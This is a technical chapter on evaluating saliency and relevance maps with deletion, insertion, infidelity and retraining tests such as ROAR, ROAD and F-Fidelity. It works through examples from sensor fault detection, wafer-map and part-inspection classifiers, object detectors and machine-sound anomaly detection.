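*A* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*h*ₖ₋₁ + *h*ₖ)/2, for *k* = 1 to *n*

A deletion test removes inputs in order of claimed relevance and plots the model's output, so a lower area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the inputs in the same order, so a higher area is better. For a classifier, the output is usually the probability of the class the model predicted for the complete input. The engineer tracks that class throughout the test, even if the model's prediction changes.

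### An example with four sensors

Suppose a model adds up the evidence of a fault from four sensors, which contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to an output of 1. Removing them in that order leaves outputs of 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0, so the deletion area is

(0.75 + 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.025)/4 = 0.3125

In reverse order, the outputs are 1, 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.6875. A random order gives an area of 0.5 on average, because the curve averaged over all orders is a straight line from the first output to the last. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) prove in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that the average curve is a straight line for any additive model.

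Inserting the sensors in the right order gives 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, with an area of 0.6875. This equals the deletion area for the reverse order because both tests run the model on the same five inputs, in opposite order. An insertion test is therefore a deletion test of the reversed ranking, if both use the same fill value.

The deletion area depends only on how a map ranks the sensors. A map that scored the four sensors 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003 would also have a deletion area of 0.3125, even though it attributes nearly the whole output to one sensor. A map can therefore get a perfect result without meeting the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues, which requires the scores to predict how far the output falls.

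### From flipped pixels to RISE

Bach and colleagues used an early version of the test in their 2015 paper on LRP, flipping the pixels of black-and-white images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant square and stopping after 100, or 15.7% of the image. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average drop in output:

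AOPC = (1/(*L* + 1)) × Σ [*f*(*x*⁽⁰⁾) − *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾)], for *k* = 0 to *L*

Here *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* replacements, *L* is the number of replacements, and a higher score is better. The researchers averaged the score over 5,040 photographs from each of three data sets. LRP scored higher than gradient maps and an older method called deconvolution on all three. Some of the researchers had also invented LRP, but the test doesn't depend on LRP's conservation law.

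On one data set, SUN397, the gradient maps did worse than a random ranking. The same classifier's gradient maps at first did clearly better than random on photographs from the collection that supplied its training images. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 images lay outside the range in which the classifier had learned to behave sensibly. A factory that tests its heatmaps on one camera's photographs should therefore repeat the test when it installs another camera.

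In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) continued the deletion until the whole image was gone and added the insertion test. They wanted a measure that did not rely on human outlines of the object. They tested four methods on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, with a standard classifier, ResNet50. One method, LIME, switches patches of the image on and off and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs.

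| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE did best on both tests, but it had an advantage because it also works by hiding pixels and recording the output. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so it's hard to tell whether a deletion area of 0.108 is good.

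*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) reports that baseline for a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, where a random ranking has a deletion area of 0.13. SmoothGrad scores 0.08, while the two versions of the paper's method score 0.13 and 0.21, no better than random. Insertion into a blurred image gives a very different result. The random ranking scores 0.31, SmoothGrad scores 0.51, and the two versions of the paper's method score 0.79 and 0.85, the higher score belonging to the version that scored 0.21 on deletion.

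Researchers disagree about which test to trust. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* calls deletion uninformative in most cases. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it in the early steps, while insertion starts from a black image. The same paper also finds that sharp maps do better at deletion and spread-out maps do better at insertion. But in *TimeREISE* (2022), which covers time series, the noisy, spiky maps of gradient methods did better at insertion. An engineer therefore can't rely on a general rule to correct for a map's shape, so it seems safest to report both tests.

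### Sensors that duplicate each other

For the two redundant sensors from the previous section, where *f*(*p*, *t*) = min(1, *p* + *t*) and both read 1, the deletion test cannot distinguish between the blank gradient map, the equal scores of Integrated Gradients and a map that gives *t* all the credit. Removing the sensors in either order gives outputs of 1, 1 and 0, so the area is always 0.75.

The insertion area is also 0.75, which looks good for an insertion test and bad for a deletion test. Both results are accurate, because either sensor can set off the alarm without the other.

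A random ranking also scores 0.75 here, rather than 0.5. Hama and colleagues show that the random average shifts whenever inputs interact, so an engineer has to measure it on the actual model. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area makes this measurement unnecessary, because the difference averages zero for random rankings of any model if both tests use the same fill value.

Partial redundancy can even keep a correct map from getting the best insertion score. In one of Hama and colleagues' examples, three inputs add 3, 2 and 1 to the output on their own, but the first two overlap and together add 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are then 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the inputs in that order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, while inserting the third before the second gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which has a larger area under the curve. Hama and colleagues don't consider either measure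 wrong, since Shapley values average over every order and the insertion test uses only one.

They also adapt the tests to models that predict a quantity, such as an engine's remaining life. This output may rise and fall as readings change and may not end near zero, so they measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends. In a test on house prices, they replaced each house's features with those of a similar real house rather than with zeros. KernelSHAP gave the best rankings overall, and Integrated Gradients was nearly as good and much faster.

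### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Two other measures, which come from research on language models, evaluate a single set of inputs *R*, such as the two top-ranked sensors:

Comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*)

Sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with only *R*)

High comprehensiveness is good because the output falls without the selected inputs, and low sufficiency is good because those inputs alone nearly restore it. In the four-sensor example, the top two sensors have a comprehensiveness of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and a sufficiency of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Both measures depend on how many inputs the engineer puts in the set but, unlike the area score, not on their order within it. AOPC is, in effect, comprehensiveness averaged over many set sizes. Either redundant sensor alone has a sufficiency of 0, which is the ideal result, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is the worst.

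Infidelity measures whether the sizes of the scores are right. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average squared error when the map's scores φ are used to predict the effect of a random change *I* to the input:

Infidelity = E[ (Σ φᵢ*I*ᵢ − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)])² ]

Suppose each of the four sensors reads 1 and the engineer sets one at random to 0. The correct map has an infidelity of 0. Doubling every score in the map leaves its deletion area at 0.3125 but raises its infidelity to 0.091. Infidelity therefore matches Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition more closely than the area score does.

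Infidelity can also distinguish between maps of the redundant sensors. If the engineer removes *p*, *t* or both, with equal probability, the blank map has an infidelity of 0.333 and the map that gives each sensor 0.5 has an infidelity of 0.167. No map can reach 0, because each sensor's score would have to be 0 and the two scores would also have to add up to 1.

However, if the engineer only removes one sensor at a time, the blank map gets a perfect score. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient minimises infidelity for tiny changes to single inputs, occlusion for the removal of single inputs, and Shapley values for a particular weighting of sets of inputs. The choice of changes can therefore determine which method scores best, so an engineer should choose the changes before seeing any results.

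Infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can contradict each other even on a simple model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a model with four inputs and an output of 20. Removing each input on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. A map that scores each input by its drop has an infidelity of 0. But the map's top two inputs have a comprehensiveness of 14 and a sufficiency of 19, and both values are worse than those of two other maps with much higher infidelity.

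Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measure should depend on what the explanation is used to claim. In inspection, comprehensiveness is the right test for the claim that a part would have passed without a particular scratch, and sufficiency is the right test for the claim that the scratch alone was enough to reject the part. A map that divides the score among the pixels should be tested with the infidelity measure.

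### Confident models

The area score also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose the four-sensor model responds twice as strongly to the same evidence but its output can't exceed 1. Deleting the sensors in the right order now gives outputs of 1, 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, for a deletion area of 0.5. A random order gives 0.71 on average, and the reverse order gives 0.875. An area of 0.5, which was no better than chance for the original model, is now the best possible. The test is also less sensitive, because swapping the two most important sensors in the deletion order no longer changes the area.

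A less confident model gives a lower deletion area, even if the map is no better. If the original model's outputs were all 40% lower, the deletion area for the right order would fall from 0.3125 to 0.1875.

Differences in classifier confidence may explain a pattern in Petsiuk and colleagues' results. They write that scores are better for ResNet50 than for VGG16, an older network, because ResNet50 is the better classifier. Insertion scores were better on ResNet50, but all four methods had a lower, and therefore better, deletion area on VGG16. Both differences would arise if VGG16 were less confident. Samek and colleagues found that AOPC rose as a network trained, and they suggested that heatmap quality could help assess a network's performance. But a network's output can also drop further as it grows more confident, so AOPC could rise even if the maps did not improve.

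*Normalized AOPC* (2024) addresses this by finding the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could reach for a given model and input, then placing the map's score between them. Its exact version uses exhaustive search, which is practical only for short inputs. For photographs, an engineer can at least avoid comparing raw areas between models, and can record the model's score before software converts it to a probability, because that score doesn't flatten out near 1.

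### Controls

Any deletion or insertion result needs at least a random ranking as a control. The engineer should run several random rankings on the same images, with the same fill value and step size.

An edge detector is a harder control. It is a simple filter that ranks pixels by local contrast, without using the model. Scratches and cracks are edges, so it could score well on an inspection model. If a relevance method does no better, its good score may reflect only the model's sensitivity to losing edges.

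*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) includes both controls. It subtracts the average result for random deletion and gives 95% confidence intervals. It also ranks the methods separately on each image and measures how well the rankings agree. The highest agreement coefficient was 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The method with the best average may therefore do poorly on the particular part an inspector is examining.

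Results should also be reported separately for each type of fault, because the area depends on the size of the defect. Suppose a scratch covers 1% of the photograph and a stain covers 30%. If a perfect map ranks the defect's pixels first, and the output falls linearly to zero as they are deleted, the deletion areas are 0.005 and 0.15. An average over both would change with the mix of faults, even if the maps stayed equally good.

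Confidence intervals should show how much the result would vary with a different sample of parts. Petsiuk and colleagues report ±0.0005 for RISE's deletion area on ResNet50, but this is the variation between three runs with different random masks. The most useful interval is for the difference in score between the map and a random ranking on the same images.

### Object detectors in two robot workspaces

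An object detector draws boxes around several things at once, which complicates the deletion test. If a photograph shows two people and the engineer erases one, the detector still reports a person. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), which introduced D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, handles this by tracking how similar the model's output remains to the original detection. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal measure, D-Deletion. At each step, it records the highest detection score among boxes that have the right class and overlap sufficiently with the original box, or zero if there are none.

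The researchers tested it with YOLOv8, a widely used detector, in two industrial settings. In the first, a person shares a workspace with a robotic arm. The data set has 96 images, each with at most one person and one gripper, and they used 18 for testing. In the second, a robotic arm assembles a battery kit. This data set has only seven images, so they explained all of them. The table gives the D-Deletion areas, where lower is better.

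| Object | LIME | RISE | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.063 | 0.124 | 0.082 |
| Gripper | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| **Average, shared workspace** | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| Individual battery | 0.281 | 0.436 | 0.031 |
| Battery holder | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| **Average, battery kit (five classes)** | 0.084 | 0.147 | 0.034 |

The results for individual batteries show why D-Deletion is useful. With D-RISE's maps, the D-Deletion area was 0.031, but the ordinary deletion area was 0.621 because the detector could still find other batteries after one was removed. LIME and RISE did much worse because each produced a single map for all the batteries in an image.

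Andres and colleagues conclude that D-RISE offers the best balance for the shared workspace, but without confidence intervals or a random ranking, the workspace results can't establish which method is better. D-RISE's average is only 0.004 better than LIME's, and LIME did better on humans, the class that matters most for safety. The paper also gives two averages for D-RISE on the battery images with 5,000 masks, 0.034 and 0.043, which differ by more than D-RISE's lead over LIME in the workspace.

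The gripper results are also a reason for caution about the test itself. With D-RISE's maps, the ordinary deletion area was 0.278 and the D-Deletion area was 0.006. No image had a second gripper to explain the difference, so the remaining detections must have come from boxes that no longer matched the gripper's position, possibly false detections in the damaged image.

Missing results can also make a method look better than it is. A sliding-window version of occlusion had the best D-Deletion area on the battery images, about 0.025, but that figure excludes the large objects for which it produced no map. In the shared workspace, it produced no maps for humans.

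### Machine sounds

Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, adapted the approach to a detector of abnormal machine sounds, using a public data set with 200 test recordings for each of 14 machine types. The detector reads a spectrogram, an image of how loud each frequency is over time. The researchers divided the spectrogram into five 1,600 Hz bands, set one band at a time to zero and recorded the change in the anomaly score. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the average relevance that each method gave to the bands.

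| Method | Overall correlation | Fan | Bearing | Toy car | Toy train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.976 | 0.889 | 0.878 | 0.961 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.239 | −0.054 | 0.922 | −0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.530 | 0.389 | 0.424 | 0.480 | 0.380 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.292 | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.509 |

Grad-CAM had the highest correlation of the four methods for the toy car but a negative correlation for the toy train, so a good result on one machine is little reason to trust the method on another.

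Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion, which also blanks out parts of the spectrogram and measures the change. Occlusion's lead is good evidence that it predicts the effect of removing a band, but weaker evidence that it would do best on a different kind of test. The paper is also inconsistent about the procedure. One passage describes retraining the detector without each band, while another describes comparing a model's outputs for the original and altered spectrograms. If the researchers retrained the detector, the changes partly reflect what a new model learned from the remaining bands.

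The study also lacks a baseline that ignores the model, like the edge detector. All four methods concentrated relevance in the low and middle frequencies, which are usually the loudest, and removing the lowest band reduced the anomaly detector's accuracy the most on the development machines. A map that copied the loudness of each band might therefore correlate well with the changes in the anomaly score, even though it contained no information about the model.

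## How the fill value and retraining change the result

Every deletion test must replace the inputs it removes with something, such as zeros, random colours, a blur or an average of the data. Any of these can produce an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training data. If the output then falls, the deletion curve doesn't show whether the removed inputs mattered or the model only responded erratically to a damaged picture.

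In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained the same type of network from scratch on photographs damaged in this way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

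The fill value can change which map scores better, even when a model behaves predictably on strange inputs. For example, the bearing score used earlier, *g* = 0.02 × (*T* − 60) + 0.1 × *v*, is 0.8 at a temperature of 70 °C and a vibration of 6. With zero as the fill value, removing temperature first gives outputs of 0.8, −0.6 and −1.2, for a deletion area of −0.4. Removing vibration first gives 0.8, 0.2 and −1.2, for an area of 0. A lower area is better, so a map that ranks temperature first scores better. If the engineer fills in the normal readings instead (60 °C and no vibration), the area is 0.5 with temperature removed first and 0.3 with vibration removed first, so a map that ranks vibration first scores better.

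An Integrated Gradients map with a reference input of zero also ranks temperature first. It would therefore score better on the zero-fill test and worse on the other, because a map tends to score better on a deletion test when both represent an absent input the same way.

### Four classifiers of wafer maps

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* shows how much the fill value matters on industrial data. The researchers trained four types of network on the 172,950 labelled wafer maps in WM-811K, which have nine labels (eight defect patterns and "none"). No manufacturing lot appeared in both the training and the test data.

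ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks, and ViT-Tiny is a standard vision transformer. Swin-Tiny is a transformer that keeps a grid of features, much as a convolutional network does. The researchers made the relevance maps for ViT-Tiny with attention rollout and those for the other three with Grad-CAM. They trained each type of network three times from different random seeds and tested 198 maps per run, or 594 per type.

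They expected a map to be more faithful if its method directly uses the parts of the network that carry information to the decision, as rollout does and Grad-CAM does not. They used zero as the fill value in the main test because WM-811K uses it for the background outside the wafer. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better. The last four columns come from a single run of each network.

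| Network and method | Zero fill, three runs | Zero fill | Random order, zero fill | Blur fill | RISE map, zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

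With zero fill, ViT-Tiny with rollout led by a wide margin. It had the lowest area in eight of the nine classes and kept its lead on the 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly, so its lower classification accuracy doesn't explain the result. Applying Grad-CAM to the same transformer raised the area to 0.492, about the same as for a random order, so the advantage came from rollout rather than from the network.

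Grad-CAM did little better than chance on any of the networks, apparently because its heatmaps varied little with the defect. ResNet18's heatmaps showed almost the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes, and DenseNet121's mostly showed a blob in one of the lower corners. On an ordinary display, the wafer pattern showed through the heatmap and made the blob appear to vary with the defect. The rank correlation between the heatmap and the positions of failed chips was 0.037 for ResNet18 and 0.015 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.318 for ViT-Tiny's rollout. Yet both convolutional networks were good classifiers, with a balanced accuracy of 0.901.

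Low resolution is a likely cause. Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 × 2 cells for wafer maps 64 pixels wide, and the two convolutional networks, in their standard form, shrink an image by the same factor. With a grid this coarse, Grad-CAM can highlight little more than one corner of the wafer map.

The order changed when the researchers replaced pixels with a blurred copy of the wafer map. ResNet18 with Grad-CAM did best, and ViT-Tiny fell to third, just ahead of Swin-Tiny. The researchers suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it for the network to recognise, so a heatmap that pinpoints the cluster gains little. This is plausible, but the blur results are hard to interpret because the study has no random ranking with blur fill. Some networks may still recognise a defect when the whole wafer map is blurred, in which case no heatmap could bring their area close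 to zero.

Neither fill value produces a realistic wafer. Filling with zero leaves holes in it, as the researchers acknowledge, and blurring creates values between "pass" and "fail" that no chip can have. It might be better to mark each removed chip as passed. The input would then change step by step from a defective wafer into a good one, and the test would show which failed chips led the network to its label.

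RISE brought all four networks to between 0.091 and 0.130. Since the networks and the test were the same, the researchers conclude that the earlier gaps came mostly from the explanation methods, not from what the networks had learned. That seems right for zero fill. But a zero-fill test favours RISE, which also sets pixels to zero, and some of the pixels it ranks highly may be ones whose removal merely disrupts the network. The researchers did not test RISE with blur fill, which would have helped to distinguish those pixels from the ones the network relies on.

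### Photographs of manufactured parts

The same researchers repeated the test on MVTec AD, a public collection of 5,354 photographs of objects and materials, such as metal nuts, transistors and leather, with the defects outlined. This time they took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further to separate good items from defective ones. They used one run of each network and 200 photographs of defective items, again with zero fill. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the heatmap and the outlined defect, divided by the total area they cover. The heatmap's area is its top-scoring half, so even a perfect map of a small defect has a low overlap.

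| Network | Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Overlap with defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.846 | 0.133 |
| ResNet18 | RISE | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.165 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.909 | 0.102 |
| Swin-Tiny | RISE | 0.709 | 0.927 | 0.162 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.944 | 0.141 |
| DenseNet121 | RISE | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.206 |
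| ViT-Tiny | Rollout | 0.770 | 0.855 | 0.244 |
| ViT-Tiny | RISE | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.116 |

RISE, which had clearly done best on wafer maps, now had a worse deletion area than Grad-CAM on all three networks that use Grad-CAM. ViT-Tiny's rollout went from the best deletion area among the network-specific methods to the worst, although it overlapped the defects more than any other map. On all four networks, the method with the better overlap had the worse deletion area, so an engineer who chose a method by comparing heatmaps with outlined defects would have picked the one that did worse on the deletion test.

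The researchers suggest that pretraining gave the networks different internal features, so a method that suited one did not suit another. They did not test a simpler possibility. These networks decide whether an item is defective, and a part with a blank hole in it looks defective, so covering the real defect might leave the output as high as before.

The insertion areas support this. They range from 0.792 to 0.944, so the networks must often have been confident of a defect while much of the picture was still blank. Nearly every masked photograph would then get the same answer, leaving RISE little basis for its ranking. A random ranking would average no difference between insertion and deletion areas, and RISE's insertion area is only 0.019 higher than its deletion area on ResNet18 and 0.001 lower on DenseNet121.

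Before running any deletion test, an inspection team can check for this problem by blanking out random patches on photographs of good parts and seeing whether the model rejects them. If it does, the team needs another fill value, which could come from the photograph of a good part suggested earlier as a reference input.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed solving the problem by training the model on altered inputs. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), begins with a relevance map for every image in both the training and the test set. The researchers replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, train a network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. If the maps rank the important pixels highest, the retrained network should do badly. The replaced pixels are no longer unfamiliar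 inputs, because the network has seen them throughout training.

The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered data sets to compare 18 methods on three collections of photographs, and they trained five networks on each data set. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on two of the collections after 90% of the pixels were removed, where lower accuracy indicates a better method.

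| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% |

With retraining, the gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking of pixels. Without retraining, both had appeared to work, because removing their top-ranked pixels quickly lowered the original network's accuracy. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse. On Food 101, after the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest were removed, the retrained network still reached 83.14% accuracy, almost as high as with the whole photographs.

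SmoothGrad-Squared differs from SmoothGrad only in squaring each gradient before averaging, while VarGrad uses the variance of the noisy gradients. Both succeed partly because they ignore sign, whereas the other methods ranked strongly negative pixels last, even though a negative score can also mark a pixel that matters. But squaring the simple maps without averaging made them only slightly better than random, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain the rest of the gain. They noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

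### Whether the new model can explain the old one

ROAR measures the accuracy of networks trained after the relevance maps were made, rather than the network the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the inputs may have been unimportant, or other inputs may contain the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a data set, while a deletion test without retraining measures a particular model.

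The difference matters for sensors. Suppose that a fault of severity *h* and the temperature of the room, *a*, affect three sensors:

*s₁* = *h* + *a*, *s₂* = *a*, *s₃* = 2*h* + *a*

The trained model calculates *s₁* − *s₂*, which gives *h* exactly. It uses *s₂*, the room thermometer, to cancel the effect of the room, so a faithful map gives *s₂* a high score. In ROAR, the engineer removes *s₂* and trains a new model. The new model can calculate *s₃* − *s₁*, which also gives *h* exactly, so the accuracy doesn't change and *s₂* appears irrelevant. But the model in the plant still depends on *s₂*. If *h* = 1 and *a* = 5, and the thermometer sticks at 0, that model's output jumps from 1 to 6.

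Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to check the effect of retraining. The data had 16 features, all sharing a source of noise, and only four carried information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they considered the worst possible order. A simple linear model lost accuracy quickly without retraining, but when it was retrained, it stayed accurate until the informative features began to be removed. They conclude that the test without retraining made a bad ranking look good.

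However, the least-squares solution for these data generally gives the uninformative features nonzero weights because they help to cancel the shared noise, so the original model did rely on them. The ordinary deletion test correctly detected this reliance, while ROAR correctly showed that the data contained enough information without those features.

Retraining can also hide a shortcut. For example, a model might reject parts by their serial number because every scratched part in the data comes from one batch. When ROAR blanks out the number, the retrained model learns to recognise scratches instead and does just as well. A faithful map therefore gets a poor score, even though it showed that the original model relied on the serial number.

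For a sensor model, it therefore seems better to test the model without retraining it and to choose fill values that imitate real failures, such as a reading frozen at its last value or stuck at the end of its scale. These inputs may still be absent from the training data, but the plant could produce them, and the engineer needs to know how the model would respond. A drop in accuracy under such a fill shows that the installed model depends on that sensor working, but does not prove that the sensor carries information about the fault.

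### Clues in the shape of the gap

Retraining creates another problem, because the new model can learn from the position of the missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR removes the object and leaves a gap on the same side. The new model can use the gap to classify every image correctly, which gives the good map the worst possible score. On wafer maps, removing a ring of failed chips along the edge would similarly leave a ring-shaped gap.

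They describe the leak with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *C* is the correct class, *M* is the mask of removed pixels and *x′* is the altered image, then

*I*(*x′*; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x′* | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x′*)

The left side limits how accurate the new model can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information leaked by the mask's shape. The third can offset this leak, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the altered image, as it is when every removed pixel has a colour that occurs nowhere else. Rong and colleagues found substantial leakage from the masks of popular methods on real images.

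Rong and colleagues' alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With this fill, retraining made no significant difference to the results, so they leave it out, which reduces computation by up to 99%. The rankings of methods also became more consistent between tests that remove the most relevant pixels first and tests that remove the least relevant first. For an inspection team, the greater advantage may be that ROAD without retraining tests the model they use instead of a retrained one.

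However, filling with the average of neighbouring pixels can partly restore a defect. If a map covers only half the width of a scratch, for example, the average will include pixels from the other half. The method also suits wafer maps poorly, because an average of "pass" and "fail" is not a possible result for a chip.

### Blurred maps do better

Both ROAR and ROAD tend to give better scores to blurry heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed this by blurring existing maps without using the model or the image. Such processing cannot add information about the model, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. A filter that replaces each relevance value with the highest value nearby improved the ROAR score in 74 comparisons and the ROAD score in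 76.

The shape of the removed area helps to explain this. Song and colleagues trained new networks on bird photographs with half of each image removed at random. Accuracy was 70.99% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.15% when they removed a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither mask used any knowledge of the model, but a network can fill in scattered missing pixels much more easily than a large missing rectangle. Across the methods they tested, the patchiness of the mask accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

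This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on small photographs. Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps slightly outperformed the paper's method, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers smoothed their maps too.

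Song and colleagues also construct a case in which a map gets a better ROAR score after processing removes all its information about the model. Only the first of two inputs predicts the label. The original map correctly identifies the input the model uses, which may be either one, while the processed map always ranks the first input highest. The processed map scores better because removing the first input always destroys the information about the label. In a factory, a heatmap that highlighted the usual location of cracks on every part could score well for the same reason, whatever the model used.

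They don't recommend abandoning ROAR or ROAD, but want researchers to report the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores. Besides the random pixels and edge detector discussed earlier, an engineer could use a random rectangle of the same area and a blurred copy of each map as controls. If the blurred copy beats the original, small differences between methods probably reflect the shape of their heatmaps.

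### Fine-tuning on random gaps

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) is a compromise between leaving the model unchanged and retraining it for every relevance map. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed. The removed parts don't depend on any relevance map, so their shape can't reveal the class, and the same copy can be used to test every method.

The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked inputs and never removes more than the copy encountered in fine-tuning. If the input has *N* elements, fine-tuning removed up to a fraction β of them, the map marks *s* elements as important and the engineer wants to remove a fraction α of those, the fraction actually removed is

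α⁺ = min(α, β*N*/*s*)

For example, a 64 × 64 wafer map has 4,096 pixels. Suppose that fine-tuning removed up to 10% of them, or about 410, and that a heatmap marks 1,024 as important. Removing half of the marked pixels would take out 512, which is over the limit, so the fraction is reduced to 0.4. The score is the resulting drop in accuracy, averaged over random selections of the marked pixels. A second score measures the drop after removing pixels that the heatmap marks as unimportant, where a smaller drop is better.

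Zheng and colleagues checked their test, F-Fidelity, on images, time series and text. They added increasing amounts of random error to an explanation method's maps, so they knew the correct order from best to worst. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier tests did. The plain version, without fine-tuning or a limit, sometimes rated completely random maps above maps that matched the known answer.

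This check assumes that the original maps are good. Adding noise to the Grad-CAM blobs from the wafer-map study would not make them meaningfully worse, so there would be no correct order to recover. F-Fidelity still tests a fine-tuned copy rather than the original model. The copy starts from the original weights, so it is closer to the original than a network trained from scratch, but fine-tuning could change which inputs it relies on. A team developing a new inspection model can avoid this difference by deploying the fine-tuned copy, which would also help meet Madsen and colleagues' validity condition.

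### Dropping variables from a chemical plant model

Engineers sometimes retrain for another reason, to simplify the model. Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021) did so in *Explainability* with a fault detector for the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used computer simulation of a chemical plant. The plant has 52 variables, including temperatures, pressures, flows and valve positions. They used 17 of the simulation's 20 faults, leaving out three that are very hard to detect.

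Researchers trained a network to detect faults using all 52 variables and calculated each variable's average relevance with the epsilon rule of LRP. They discarded variables below a threshold, initially 1% of the highest relevance, trained a new network on the rest and repeated the process. The detector went from 52 variables to 30 and then 24, while its test accuracy rose from 91.55% to 93.23%. A second network, which identified the type of fault, went from 52 variables to 33, and its accuracy rose from 81.90% to 83.15%.

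They then gave the networks earlier readings of the remaining variables and pruned again. Detection reached 96.43% with two previous readings, and diagnosis reached 88.41% with ten. This is useful for an operator who wants a smaller model because, at least in the simulation, a network with 24 variables and their recent history detected faults more accurately than the original network did with all 52.

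The results are much weaker evidence that LRP correctly explained the original network. Many of a plant's variables carry much of the same information. For example, the simulation includes both the measured flow of one raw material and the setting that controls it, and a new network trained without one can often use the other. The researchers also did not test dropping the same number of variables at random, so the contribution of the relevance scores is unknown.

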